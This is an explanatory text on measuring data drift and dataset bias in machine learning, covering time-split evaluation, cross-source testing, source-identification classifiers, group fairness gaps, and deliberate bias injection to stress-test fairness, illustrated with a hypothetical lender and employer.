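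Holzinger and Colletti's results also suggest that portraits from the 1970s are unusually difficult. All 21 of their models trained through 1944 did worse on later years than on 1944. Of the 21 trained through 1978, 18 did better on later years than on 1978. A model doesn't improve after training ends, so the later portraits must have been easier. Average decay mixes the effect of a model's age with the difficulty of each period, because the last period appears in many future cells and the first in none.

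A ratio of 90% can also overstate how well the old model held up. Guessing would get half the portraits right. A fresh model would have scored 36 percentage points above that, and the old model scored about 27 points above it, or three quarters as much.

The ratio can help a lender decide how long a model remains usable. Iovine and colleagues define the stability horizon as the furthest future period at which g still meets a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the lender's 2021 model has a horizon of two years, since its ratios over the next three years are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92. In a test on satellite images of land use, two methods had nearly the same accuracy in their own period, 32.8% and 32.5%, but their horizons averaged 2.9 and 5.1 years with a lenient threshold of 0.6.

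Their drift horizon is less informative. It adds up changes in raw accuracy beyond a small tolerance and records when the total passes a threshold. It counts improvements as well as losses and doesn't adjust for harder data. On the satellite images it averaged between 6.0 and 6.7 years for every method, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. But they could observe only six years ahead and entered a 7 whenever the total stayed below the threshold. Eight of the ten yearly values are 7s for the one method whose values they list, so the common limit may reflect little more than where the data end.

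A fresh model is also a poor standard if the new labels are wrong. Suppose the clerks began recording cash repayments as defaults in 2024. A model trained on that year's loans could learn, through proxies for country of birth, to predict these false defaults. It would be accurate on the faulty labels, while the 2021 model would look outdated because it correctly predicted that the borrowers would repay. The matrix could look the same if repayment had really changed, so the lender would have to check the recorded defaults against its cash ledger.

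### Forward in time and backward

Holzinger and Colletti's matrix can't show whether predicting the future is harder than predicting the past, because each model has already trained on the earlier periods. That comparison requires models trained on only one period each. Thomas and colleagues trained such models on three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, with a separate language model for each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

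They measured each model's loss, the penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next. To allow for some years being harder, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where s is the training year and t the test year. This excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily with distance. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when the same two years were reversed. One likely reason is that people writing in 2022 still mention the events and products of 2015, while nobody writing in 2015 could mention those of 2022.

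Another problem with random splits is that they let a model learn from 2024 loans and then test it on 2021 loans. This is probably easier than predicting later loans from earlier ones, and it never happens in use.

### When a new source looks like a new year

All three text collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In 2017 the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply than in any other year. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to a change in how Common Crawl collected pages. It had begun adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites in the Alexa ranking. Someone who knew only the dates might conclude instead that people had suddenly started writing about different things.

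The expansion might also explain part of the forward penalty. A model trained on the narrower archive from before 2017 has no examples of the kinds of site added later, while a model trained afterwards probably has examples of both the old and new kinds. The expansion can't explain everything, because the text also changed gradually in other years. Filtering doesn't seem responsible either, since the quality scores used to filter pages stayed nearly constant in two of the collections. Some changes come from the world itself. In the two collections that extend far enough, the estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

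A lender can face the same confusion. If it started accepting applications through a broker's website in 2024, accuracy for that year might be low because the broker's customers are different. The lender could recompute the 2024 column using only people who applied at a branch, as everyone did before. If accuracy returned to its earlier level, the new source would be the likelier cause. The lender would need a record of how each application arrived to run this check.

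### How quickly a test score goes out of date

Benchmarks often combine test cases from many years into a single score. Thomas and colleagues examined how well such a score predicts later performance. They tested 19 language models on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as answering medical questions, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws. The models stayed fixed, so any change in their scores came from the test cases.

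For each model and dataset, they tried to predict the next year's score from the scores for earlier years. On a scale from 0 to 1, using the average of all past years gave a mean error of 0.031, and using only the latest year gave 0.020. Chronos-2, a specialised forecasting model, was hardly better, with an error of 0.019. Its advantage was clearer with monthly scores, where its error was 0.013, compared with 0.017 for using only the latest month, presumably because single months are noisier.

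Old scores can also lead an organisation to choose the wrong model. On one set of research papers, Llama-3.1-70B had the best all-years average for each of 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B, in the version that reasons before answering, performed best in ten of them. The average still came mostly from years before Qwen had moved ahead.

Scores can rise or fall as the test cases get newer. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news articles but worse at predicting citations in more recent papers. The lender therefore has to calculate the scores year by year, rather than assume that its older loans make a model look too good.

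The latest year is the most relevant for 2025, but using it alone can leave too few people in a small group to measure its approval rate with any precision. The lender's test set, for example, has 63 repayers born abroad, or only about 16 for each of the four years.

### Tests by year and by group

Overall accuracy can stay the same while one group's results get worse, so there should also be a drift matrix for each group, or one whose cells contain the gap between groups. Much of the evidence on how these gaps change comes from Folktables, the US census data on which Ceccon and colleagues tested their bias measures. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Folktables, which is drawn from a large annual survey and has separate datasets for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018.

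A model was trained on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested on each year through 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, while its demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant. The constant gap offers limited reassurance because it ignores the labels, so a fixed model's gap can change only if the people in the data change. If people with the same jobs and education start earning more, the model's accuracy changes but this gap does not. That is likely with a fixed threshold, because more people in the same jobs pass $50,000 as wages rise.

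The equal opportunity gap, which does use the real outcomes, also stayed nearly constant in further tests by Ding and colleagues. This is stronger evidence of stability, though it covers only four years, none of which included a recession.

Comparisons over longer periods are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues trained one model on 1994 data and another on 2018 data, again with a threshold of $50,000. The 1994 model correctly identified 58.0% of the high earners among White people and 46.5% among Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. The gap for the 2018 model was 14.8 points. The researchers conclude that newer and larger datasets do not automatically reduce such gaps. The increase doesn't show that inequality grew, because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994, when only about a quarter of people earned more, and because the two datasets come from different surveys.

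*ShapShift* (2026) uses the same state-by-year datasets to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two of them, for example Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017. That pair differs in both state and year, so it can't isolate the effect of time, which requires comparing different years within the same state.

Outside the United States, a model's relative performance across groups has also changed between surveys. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026) tested a model, built from national surveys between 2007 and 2014, that identifies children who are too short for their age. In the 2018 and 2022 surveys, it performed better for rural children than for urban ones, a change from the pattern in held-out data from the earlier surveys. Testing on a random split of the earlier data had not revealed this change.

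The newest census results come from *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, in which Ceross and Zhu (2026) trained a model on 2013 data to predict whether someone was employed and at work. They tested it in 29 states on every year from 2014 to 2024 except 2020, when the Census Bureau released records with experimental weights instead of its standard one-year estimates. They compared this unchanged model with one they updated at fixed intervals. They measured the gap between Black and White people in the false-positive rate, which here is the share of people not at work whom the model predicts to be at work.

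Whether updating narrowed the gap depended on how Ceross and Zhu counted people, even though the models and predictions were the same. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap by 0.69 percentage points on average. When they weighted each record by the number of residents it represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. Updating raised the false-positive rate for Black people under both methods, by 0.56 and 1.06 points respectively. An auditor who looked only at the gap in the equal-count results would have seen it shrink and missed this increase. Ceross and Zhu give no margins of error for these census figures and do not present them as national estimates.

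They also show that small samples make gaps look larger than they are. Suppose a model has a false-positive rate of 50% for both groups, so the true gap is zero. In a sample with 500 relevant people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the measured rates will differ slightly by chance. If the auditor records only the size of each difference and not its direction, these chance differences can't cancel out, and the average measured gap is two percentage points. Now suppose an updated model has a true gap of five points. Chance barely inflates a gap that large, so the auditor will on average measure an increase of about three points instead of five. Averaging over ten years makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

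The effect is much larger for the lender. With 16 repayers born abroad in each year's test set, the lender would measure an average gap of about nine percentage points even if the model approved 70% of repayers in both groups. The lender can avoid this inflation by keeping the sign of each year's gap, positive when the model favours people born in the country and negative when it favours people born abroad. Chance differences then tend to cancel when the lender averages over the years, although each year's result remains as uncertain as before.

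## What does testing one algorithm on different data sources reveal?

Suppose the lender takes over a smaller rival and wants to use one model for both firms' customers. Both firms' loans cover the same years, so time can't explain any difference between the two datasets. But the rival may have attracted different kinds of borrowers, and it may have counted loans as defaulted sooner.

The lender could train a model on one firm's loans and test it on the other's to measure how well the rules learned from one source work on another. The lender could also train a classifier to guess which firm a loan came from, which measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. These tests can give opposite results. If the firms write dates differently, a classifier can identify the source of every loan, while a repayment model that ignores date format may work equally well on both.

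### Training on one source and testing on the others

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained the same algorithm separately on six photograph collections and tested each model on all six. One task was to find pictures of cars, scored by average precision, which is high when a model ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The models averaged 53.4% on new pictures from their own collection and 27.5% on the other collections.

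Collections differ in difficulty, as years do, so comparing models on the same test data is again safer. At finding people, the model trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other collections, because two of them were much easier. When all six models were tested on ImageNet's car data, the ImageNet model scored 57.4% and the other five averaged 29.4%.

Torralba and Efros suggest several causes, such as collectors preferring certain scenes and labellers using different names for the same thing. Another is the choice of pictures without the object. A model learns what a car is partly from pictures without one, so if none of those shows a bus, it may mistake buses for cars. When Torralba and Efros added car-free pictures from all six collections to the test, performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections.

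Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, ran the same kind of test on language models. They used seven large datasets of web text, all taken from Common Crawl but extracted and filtered in different ways. Crawl dates could add to the differences, since Common Crawl widened its collection in 2017. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on 3.2 billion tokens from each dataset, and another on the same number of tokens drawn equally from all seven.

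They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The results for four of the corpora and the mixture were:

| Test text | Trained on C4 | Trained on RefinedWeb | Trained on DCLM | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on the mixture |
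|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 37.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 45.4 | 32.3 | 57.2 | 33.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

On text from each corpus, the model trained on that corpus did best. The C4 model's perplexity was almost the same on FineWeb-Edu text (31.4) as on C4 text (30.5). But FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of educational pages and is easier to predict, and the model trained on it reached a perplexity of 23.7 on FineWeb-Edu text.

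The model trained on the mixture came second on all seven corpora. Its perplexity was 32.8 on C4 text, even though only a seventh of its training text came from C4. It did best on two outside benchmarks, by a small margin. On Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 42.7, against 44.6 for the best model trained on a single corpus. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) reports a similar pattern for six image collections, where an equal mixture had the lowest average loss.

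A gap in perplexity doesn't show whether users would notice a difference. DCLM text often has a blank line after each sentence, and a model trained on other text would assign those blank lines a low probability. Some of the C4 model's perplexity of 54.8 on DCLM text may therefore come from layout.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the first version in 2018. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version had fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same model.

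Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, using data from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculated a pooled AUC of 0.65 and attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported that results at individual sites ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

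Part of the gap came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, while the 2021 study used clinical criteria. One of the study's researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the researchers considered its definition imprecise.

Different definitions can't explain everything, though. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one clinical definition of sepsis to 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC of the model's first version still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They also tested the second version, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. Each health system had tuned this version, but not the first, on its own past patients.

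| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but its AUC still varied by ten points between sites. A mismatch between training and test hospitals is unlikely to explain this, because each system had tuned the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay and when patients have more complex illnesses. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, about an earlier study of nine hospitals, likewise reports that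 such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill. Nobody ran the second version without tuning at these four sites, so how much the tuning helped is unknown.

The alert threshold may matter more to patients than the AUC. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14. With Emory's threshold of 37, it would have flagged fewer, but its AUC would have been the same because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients.

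The AUC of 0.82 also doesn't cover some of the patients the model is meant to help. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients because the model can't score them reliably.

### Guessing where an example came from

Torralba and Efros also introduced the second kind of test, as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections, then tested whether it could identify which collection new pictures came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Differences in subject didn't fully explain this. When they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% by chance. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another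 had many racing cars.

Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. Liu and He repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned pictures from Common Crawl). They trained a network on a million pictures from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, even though they could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked.

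To check that the method doesn't create differences where none exist, Liu and He divided pictures from YFCC at random into three groups. A network could memorise which group its training pictures belonged to, but its accuracy on new pictures was about 33%. (Accuracy reliably above chance can also serve as a formal statistical test that two samples differ.)

Collections with a similar origin were harder to tell apart. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four were the ones that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl.

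They also tested whether the network was relying on technical traces, such as the way a website compresses its files. When they changed the colours of the pictures, added noise or blurred them, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. Shrinking the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels reduced it to 68.4%. They concluded that the network used more than these traces.

### Picture content or picture size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. They point out that one of Liu and He's networks reached 72.4% accuracy with only 7,000 parameters, which is hard to explain if the task requires understanding pictures that experts can't match to a collection. They also found that the three collections contain pictures of different sizes. Researchers resize all pictures to the same dimensions before training, but enlarging a small picture leaves different traces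 from shrinking a large one.

The paper's best evidence that the networks respond to image size comes from meaningless computer-generated patterns. Three networks trained to recognise which collection a picture came from assigned 75% to 83% of 1,000 patterns of 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where pictures of that size are common. With patterns of 640 by 640 pixels, their most frequent answer was CC, at 49% to 57%. The patterns had no content that could explain the change, so size must have caused it.

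Two other experiments are less conclusive. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging it again reduced accuracy from about 85% to 70%, but this also removes detail from the content. Saleknia and Sabokrou then subtracted a shrunken and re-enlarged copy of each picture from the original and trained networks on what remained. Accuracy was 88% to 89%, which they attribute to traces of resizing, but what remained also contains fine detail such as the edges of objects. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) found that outlines alone were enough for 71% to 73% accuracy.

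To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. Its developers trained it to produce similar features for differently cropped and scaled versions of the same picture. Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the pictures into three clusters by their features, without using the source labels, and matched the clusters to the collections in the way that gave the highest accuracy. That accuracy was 47%, compared with 33% by chance. The same method sorted a standard set of pictures into ten kinds of object with 82% accuracy. They conclude that most of the apparent difference between the collections disappears once technical traces are removed.

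That conclusion is too strong, because clustering finds the largest divisions among pictures, which may not be the divisions between sources. Two collections could have the same mix of portraits, landscapes and products, with one photographed entirely in India and the other in Norway. Clustering would probably separate portraits from landscapes and match the sources about as well as chance, despite the difference in country. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters and still found little agreement with the sources, but ten clusters could also follow subject rather than country.

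The features contain more information about the sources than the clusters show. A simple classifier trained on the same features with source labels reached 67%. Saleknia and Sabokrou discount this result because the features also contain technical traces. The same kind of classifier could distinguish DataComp pictures from copies enlarged by a super-resolution program 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. The classifier's 67% may therefore overstate the difference in content, while the clusters' 47% probably understates it. Saleknia and Sabokrou also acknowledge that DINOv2, which was trained on web pictures, may miss specialised or very fine distinctions.

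Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence by discarding the original pixels. Their network identified the source of 82.0% of the original pictures. They then had a model describe each picture in one sentence, and a classifier that read only these descriptions identified the source 63.8% of the time. Accuracy was 66.1% with paragraph-long descriptions and about 52% with a list of the objects present. They also had one image generator draw new pictures from the one-sentence descriptions, and a classifier identified the original source of 58.1% of them. Since all the new pictures came from the same generator, the size of the original pictures could have affected this result only through the descriptions.

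So Liu and He were right that the collections differ in content. Flickr users upload many outdoor scenes, for example, while DataComp has many product photographs on plain backgrounds. But their 84.7% accuracy doesn't measure how large these differences are. It also can't be split between content and size, because the clues overlap. A product photograph may be recognisable by both its white background and its small size.

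### Traces in text and in models' outputs

Mansour and Heckel found that a classifier can tell text corpora apart too. It identified whether text came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb with 74.8% accuracy, although the datasets' makers had filtered them in similar ways. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

Layout explains part of this. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. They also had a language model rewrite the texts. Accuracy was still 79.5% when they let the model choose its own layout, but fell to 66.0% when they told it to avoid line breaks and lists where possible. Using word frequencies alone gave 63.5% accuracy. The sources therefore also differ in vocabulary and subject, but less than the original 87.4% suggests.

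Models reproduce these traces. Mansour and Heckel had three published language models, each trained on a different corpus, generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.2% of the generated texts, almost the same as its 89.8% on original text. Similarly, when Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each of the three collections, a classifier could identify the collection behind 77.6% of the generated pictures.

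A classifier that identifies the likely source of generated text can help investigate a model whose developer hasn't disclosed its training data. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models trained on known mixtures of sources, such as books, code and Wikipedia. The proportions of each source in the generated text roughly matched those in the training data, although the classifier mistook some Common Crawl text for C4, which is itself part of Common Crawl. The method requires samples of the likely sources. It also prompts the model with a single token, so it doesn't work directly on chatbots, which respond with a greeting.

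Mansour and Heckel compared chatbots' answers to the same prompts. Their small classifier could hardly distinguish DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o on one popular set of prompts, which they took as a hint that DeepSeek's training data included GPT-4o's answers. They showed that such training makes models more alike by training a third model, Qwen, on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. A stronger classifier's accuracy in distinguishing Qwen from GPT-4o then fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes their suspicion plausible but doesn't prove it, since models can become similar in other ways.

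In an earlier version of the paper, Mansour and Heckel called these traces "bias", as image researchers do. They switched to "fingerprints" because readers might take "bias" to mean social bias, such as stereotypes about race or gender. Liu and He draw the same distinction with the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but represents very little of the world.

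### Which differences affect people?

How easily a classifier can identify a data source is a poor guide to whether people will be harmed. Suppose the lender's file and its rival's are identical except that people born abroad make up 6% of one and 12% of the other. Given equal numbers of loans from each, a classifier that knew every borrower's country of birth could identify which file a loan came from only 53% of the time, because most borrowers in both were born in the country. Yet one file has half as many examples of people born abroad. A difference in date format could let a classifier identify the source of every loan without harming anyone.

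A harmless trace of the data's source becomes dangerous when it predicts the outcome. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports both kinds of test on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A network could identify the source of over 99.9% of X-rays from two of them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, so knowing the hospital helped considerably in guessing the diagnosis.

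A model trained on both hospitals' X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. When each hospital was tested separately, so that the marker no longer helped, the model scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. At the third system, Indiana, the model scored 0.815.

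Zech and colleagues then varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain. But the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared only when the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

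The lender faces the same risk if it pools the two firms' loans, even though mixing sources helped the language models. If 30% of the rival's borrowers defaulted but only 10% of the lender's did, a model could learn to recognise the rival's forms and give a high risk rating to everyone who used them, including people with sound finances. The lender should therefore calculate the AUC within each firm as well as for the combined file.

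It should also check whether both firms recorded the outcome in the same way. Some of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate came from labelling, because the software that labelled its radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when it was mentioned only as a possibility. Similarly, if the rival recorded a default after 60 days in arrears and the lender after 90, a model trained on both files could penalise people for borrowing from the rival.

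Comparisons between groups also have to account for the source. Black patients made up 66% of visits at Emory, where the second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.90, and 15% at Michigan, where it had 0.82. Combining the two sites could make the model look better for Black patients just because more of them went to Emory. Wong and colleagues compared groups at each site and found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But they counted patients as having sepsis only if they received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the comparison could not have revealed it, because the missed cases would not have counted as sepsis.

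## How is a known bias put into data on purpose?

In bias injection, the analyst makes a known change to the data and keeps everything else the same. If the outputs then change by more than they would by chance, the alteration is the cause. The cause is harder to identify when a model does worse on another hospital's patients or on next year's loans, because many differences could be responsible.

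The examples here use an invented employer that wants to predict which job applicants are qualified. It has records of 12,500 past applicants, a fifth from group B and the rest from group A. The records list 30% of each group as qualified.

### The procedure

1. Split the records at random into training, validation and test sets before changing anything. With an 80-10-10 split, which Ceccon and colleagues used for most of their datasets, the employer has 10,000 training records. They cover 8,000 people in group A, 2,400 of them qualified, and 2,000 in group B, 600 of them qualified.
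2. Alter only the training and validation sets.
3. Leave the test set as it was. This is the clean test set, and every model takes the same test.
4. Vary the dose. The employer might flip 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the labels in question.
5. At each dose, train several models with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as which labels to flip and in what order to present the training examples.
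6. Plot an output, such as the equal opportunity gap, against the dose, and show how much it varies between seeds.
7. Run a control that alters the same number of records without regard to group.

The employer has to split the records into training and test sets before flipping any labels. Otherwise the test set would contain the same false labels, and a model that reproduced them would score well. In an example in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) removed more and more of one group and applied a fairness correction. The corrected model seemed to improve as the bias increased when it was tested on the biased data, but it barely improved on the unaltered data.

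Although no model trains on the validation set, altering it can change the results, because analysts use it to choose settings, including the score above which a case counts as positive. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, researchers changed "dense" to "not dense" for some mammograms from the scanner manufacturer that supplied 89% of the images. They then set the threshold so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would be false positives. The model found 89.8% of that manufacturer's dense cases when the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% when they were altered. Each mislabelled image that the model correctly flagged counted as a false positive, so the researchers had to raise the threshold to get back to 10%.

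Correct validation labels therefore represent an organisation that has paid for a small, carefully checked sample. Altered labels represent the probably more common case of an organisation that doesn't know it has a problem.

The doses should include realistic ones. Ceccon and colleagues used 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%, which leaves a large gap between 20% and 80%, where the effect might start to level off. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered data and ten on the original, and tested them all on clean data. This simpler design can detect an effect at 25%, but with only one dose it can't show how the effect grows.

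### Why one run is not enough

Two models trained on identical data can differ considerably in how they treat groups. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) measured this in speech recognition by adapting one model with different levels of audio compression and different seeds, then comparing error rates between ethnic groups. In a balanced comparison of three compression levels and three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between groups and compression for 8.3%. Someone who had trained only one model per compression level could easily have mistaken the effect of the seed for an effect of compression.

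Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because across six seeds the overall error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, compared with 8.57 points on a more varied collection. But the seed doesn't always matter this much. Compression explained most of the variation in the gaps by age and gender, and the seed's influence shrank on most measures when the researchers used about twice as much training data, from more varied recordings. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) had already found large variation between runs in other kinds of model, mostly due to the order of the training examples.

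The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the output. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates takes five runs per setting for ethnic groups and 94 for accents. They consider these figures accurate only to an order of magnitude because they estimated the spread from six runs. The employer should therefore do a few trial runs on its own data before choosing the number of seeds. It should also use the same seeds at every dose, so that an unusual seed affects all the doses.

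Training more models with different seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set, and the employer's has only 75 qualified people in group B. This uncertainty affects comparisons between doses less, because every model is tested on the same 75 people.

### What to compare it with

Flipping labels in group B adds errors to the data and concentrates them in one group. To separate these two effects, an employer that flips 20% of group B's positive labels, or 120 labels, can compare the result with a control. In the control, it would flip 120 positive labels drawn from both groups, on average 96 in group A and 24 in group B. The recorded share of qualified people would then fall to 28.8% in both groups. If the gap between groups widens only when all 120 errors are in group B, the cause is their concentration there.

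Removing people needs a different control, because it also shrinks the training set, and a smaller set can make any model worse. If the employer deletes 1,600 people from group B, 8,400 people remain in the set. The control would delete 1,600 people at random from the whole set, which would leave about 1,680 in group B.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that reach decisions together. In the main experiments, the researchers injected gender-biased responses. In the control, they injected responses that did not depend on gender and kept the networks, datasets and number of runs the same. The comparison tested whether the models were reacting to the bias or just to the extra information.

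### A catalogue of alterations

The table gives the average effect of several alterations on the employer's training set.

| Alteration | People in group B | Group B's share of the set | Recorded as qualified in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Remove 80% of group B at random | 400 | 4.8% | 30% |
| Remove 80% of group B's positive cases | 1,520 | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Flip 20% of group B's positive labels to negative | 2,000 | 20% | 24% |
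| Flip 20% of all group B's labels | 2,000 | 20% | 38% |

Removing members of a group at random leaves fewer examples but doesn't distort them. The dose is u = 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the group that the analyst keeps. Ceccon and colleagues also define r as the factor by which the group's share of the data shrinks, which isn't quite the same, because removing people also makes the whole dataset smaller. Keeping a fifth of group B leaves 400 of 8,400 people, or 4.8%. To reduce the group's share to 4%, a fifth of its original value, the employer would have to keep only 333.

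Removing only a group's positive cases makes the group look less qualified than it is. In group B, 120 of the 600 qualified people remain, along with all 1,400 unqualified people. The recorded share of qualified people falls from 30% to 7.9%, although every remaining label is correct. A company archive would have a similar bias if it had lost the files of successful applicants from one office.

Flipping labels keeps everyone in the data but makes some records false. The dose is f = Pr(y′ = negative | y = positive, s = B), where y is the original label, y′ the altered one and s the group. With f = 0.2, 120 qualified people are recorded as unqualified, and the recorded rate falls from 30% (600/2,000) to 24% (480/2,000). If the employer instead flipped a fifth of all group B's labels, positive and negative, 120 qualified people would be recorded as unqualified but 280 unqualified people would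 be recorded as qualified, so the recorded rate would rise to 38%.

Real assessors probably make more mistakes about borderline cases than obvious ones, so the mammogram researchers altered labels only in the less dense of the two "dense" categories. The employer could similarly flip labels only for applicants with middling test scores. When the mammogram researchers selected a patient, they changed the labels on all of that patient's images together.

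Adding noise to a feature, such as random errors in group B's recorded years of experience, makes that feature less informative for the group. Subtracting two years from everyone in group B instead makes the whole group look less experienced. Values can also go missing, which Akpinar and colleagues simulate by setting a feature to zero for a chosen share of the smaller group. They leave the test features unaltered, which implicitly assumes that the recording fault will be fixed before the model is used. If the fault would continue, the test features need the same alteration.

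To add a proxy, Ceccon and colleagues create a column x = s + v, where s is the protected attribute, coded as 0 or 1, and v is random noise with a mean of zero. Less noise makes a stronger proxy. In the employer's data, the correlation between x and group membership is 0.5 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.69, and 0.75 when the standard deviation is 0.35. To weaken existing proxies, they repeatedly delete the feature most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, until a classifier using the remaining features predicts the attribute no better than chance. Deleting features is a less precise test than adding one, because a deleted feature may also contain legitimate information about the outcome.

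Omitting a variable means deleting a feature that affects the outcome. If the employer deletes the score on a skills test, a model has to rely on whatever else predicts skill, such as the applicant's district. This can put group B at a disadvantage if its members live in different districts for reasons unrelated to skill.

The test set is normally left unchanged, but a column added to or deleted from the training data must also be added to or deleted from the test set, because a model needs the same columns in both. The people and labels in the test set stay the same.

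### Three tools

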